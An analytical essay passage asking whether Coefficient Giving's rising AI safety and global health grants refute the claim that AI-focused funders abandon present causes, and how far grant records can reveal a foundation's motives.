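Coefficient Giving greatly increased both its AI safety grants and its global health grants in the same year, and has promised billions more for malaria and other health programmes. It is a clear counterexample to the claim that every funder who takes AI catastrophe seriously will let its funding for present causes shrink to nothing.

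A critic can fall back on a narrower claim, that funders would abandon present people if they really maximised expected value over the whole future. Coefficient Giving's grants don't refute this, since it openly declines to compare its worldviews in this way. No other funder's grants could refute it either, because the critic could answer that any funder who bought bed nets must not be a true maximiser. The claim is a calculation about a hypothetical funder, so a critic who uses it against a real one needs separate evidence of how that funder decides.

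Coefficient Giving's record is less flattering on present AI harms, on which it has spent about as little as a critic would have guessed. This doesn't prove that it broke a promise, because funding global health and AI safety is not a promise to fund audits of hiring software. If a foundation did promise to fund such audits and its grant lists showed none for several years, that would be much stronger evidence of insincerity than any calculation about future lives.

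It is hard to infer a foundation's motives from its grants. A foundation might buy malaria nets out of concern for children in the Congo, to protect its reputation, or because GiveWell can handle large sums with little supervision, and the grant would look the same. The donors may also have made the choice. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, and Coefficient Giving says it has deferred more to Good Ventures' wish to spend faster. Even if all its staff were strong longtermists, its published totals could be the same as they are now if the donors insisted on funding malaria work.

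A budget cut would reveal more about Coefficient Giving's priorities, because it has not had to choose between causes while its budget was growing. It says that the future funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets", so a crash in AI shares could force it to cut something. Even a large cut to bednets would not clearly show that it cared little about malaria. Coefficient Giving has long held that its funding for GiveWell should rise and fall more than its other grants as its budget changes, because it thinks the value of an extra dollar there changes more slowly. If so, moving money in and out of GiveWell's programmes loses less value than moving it elsewhere, and a funder who cared deeply about malaria might make the same cut.
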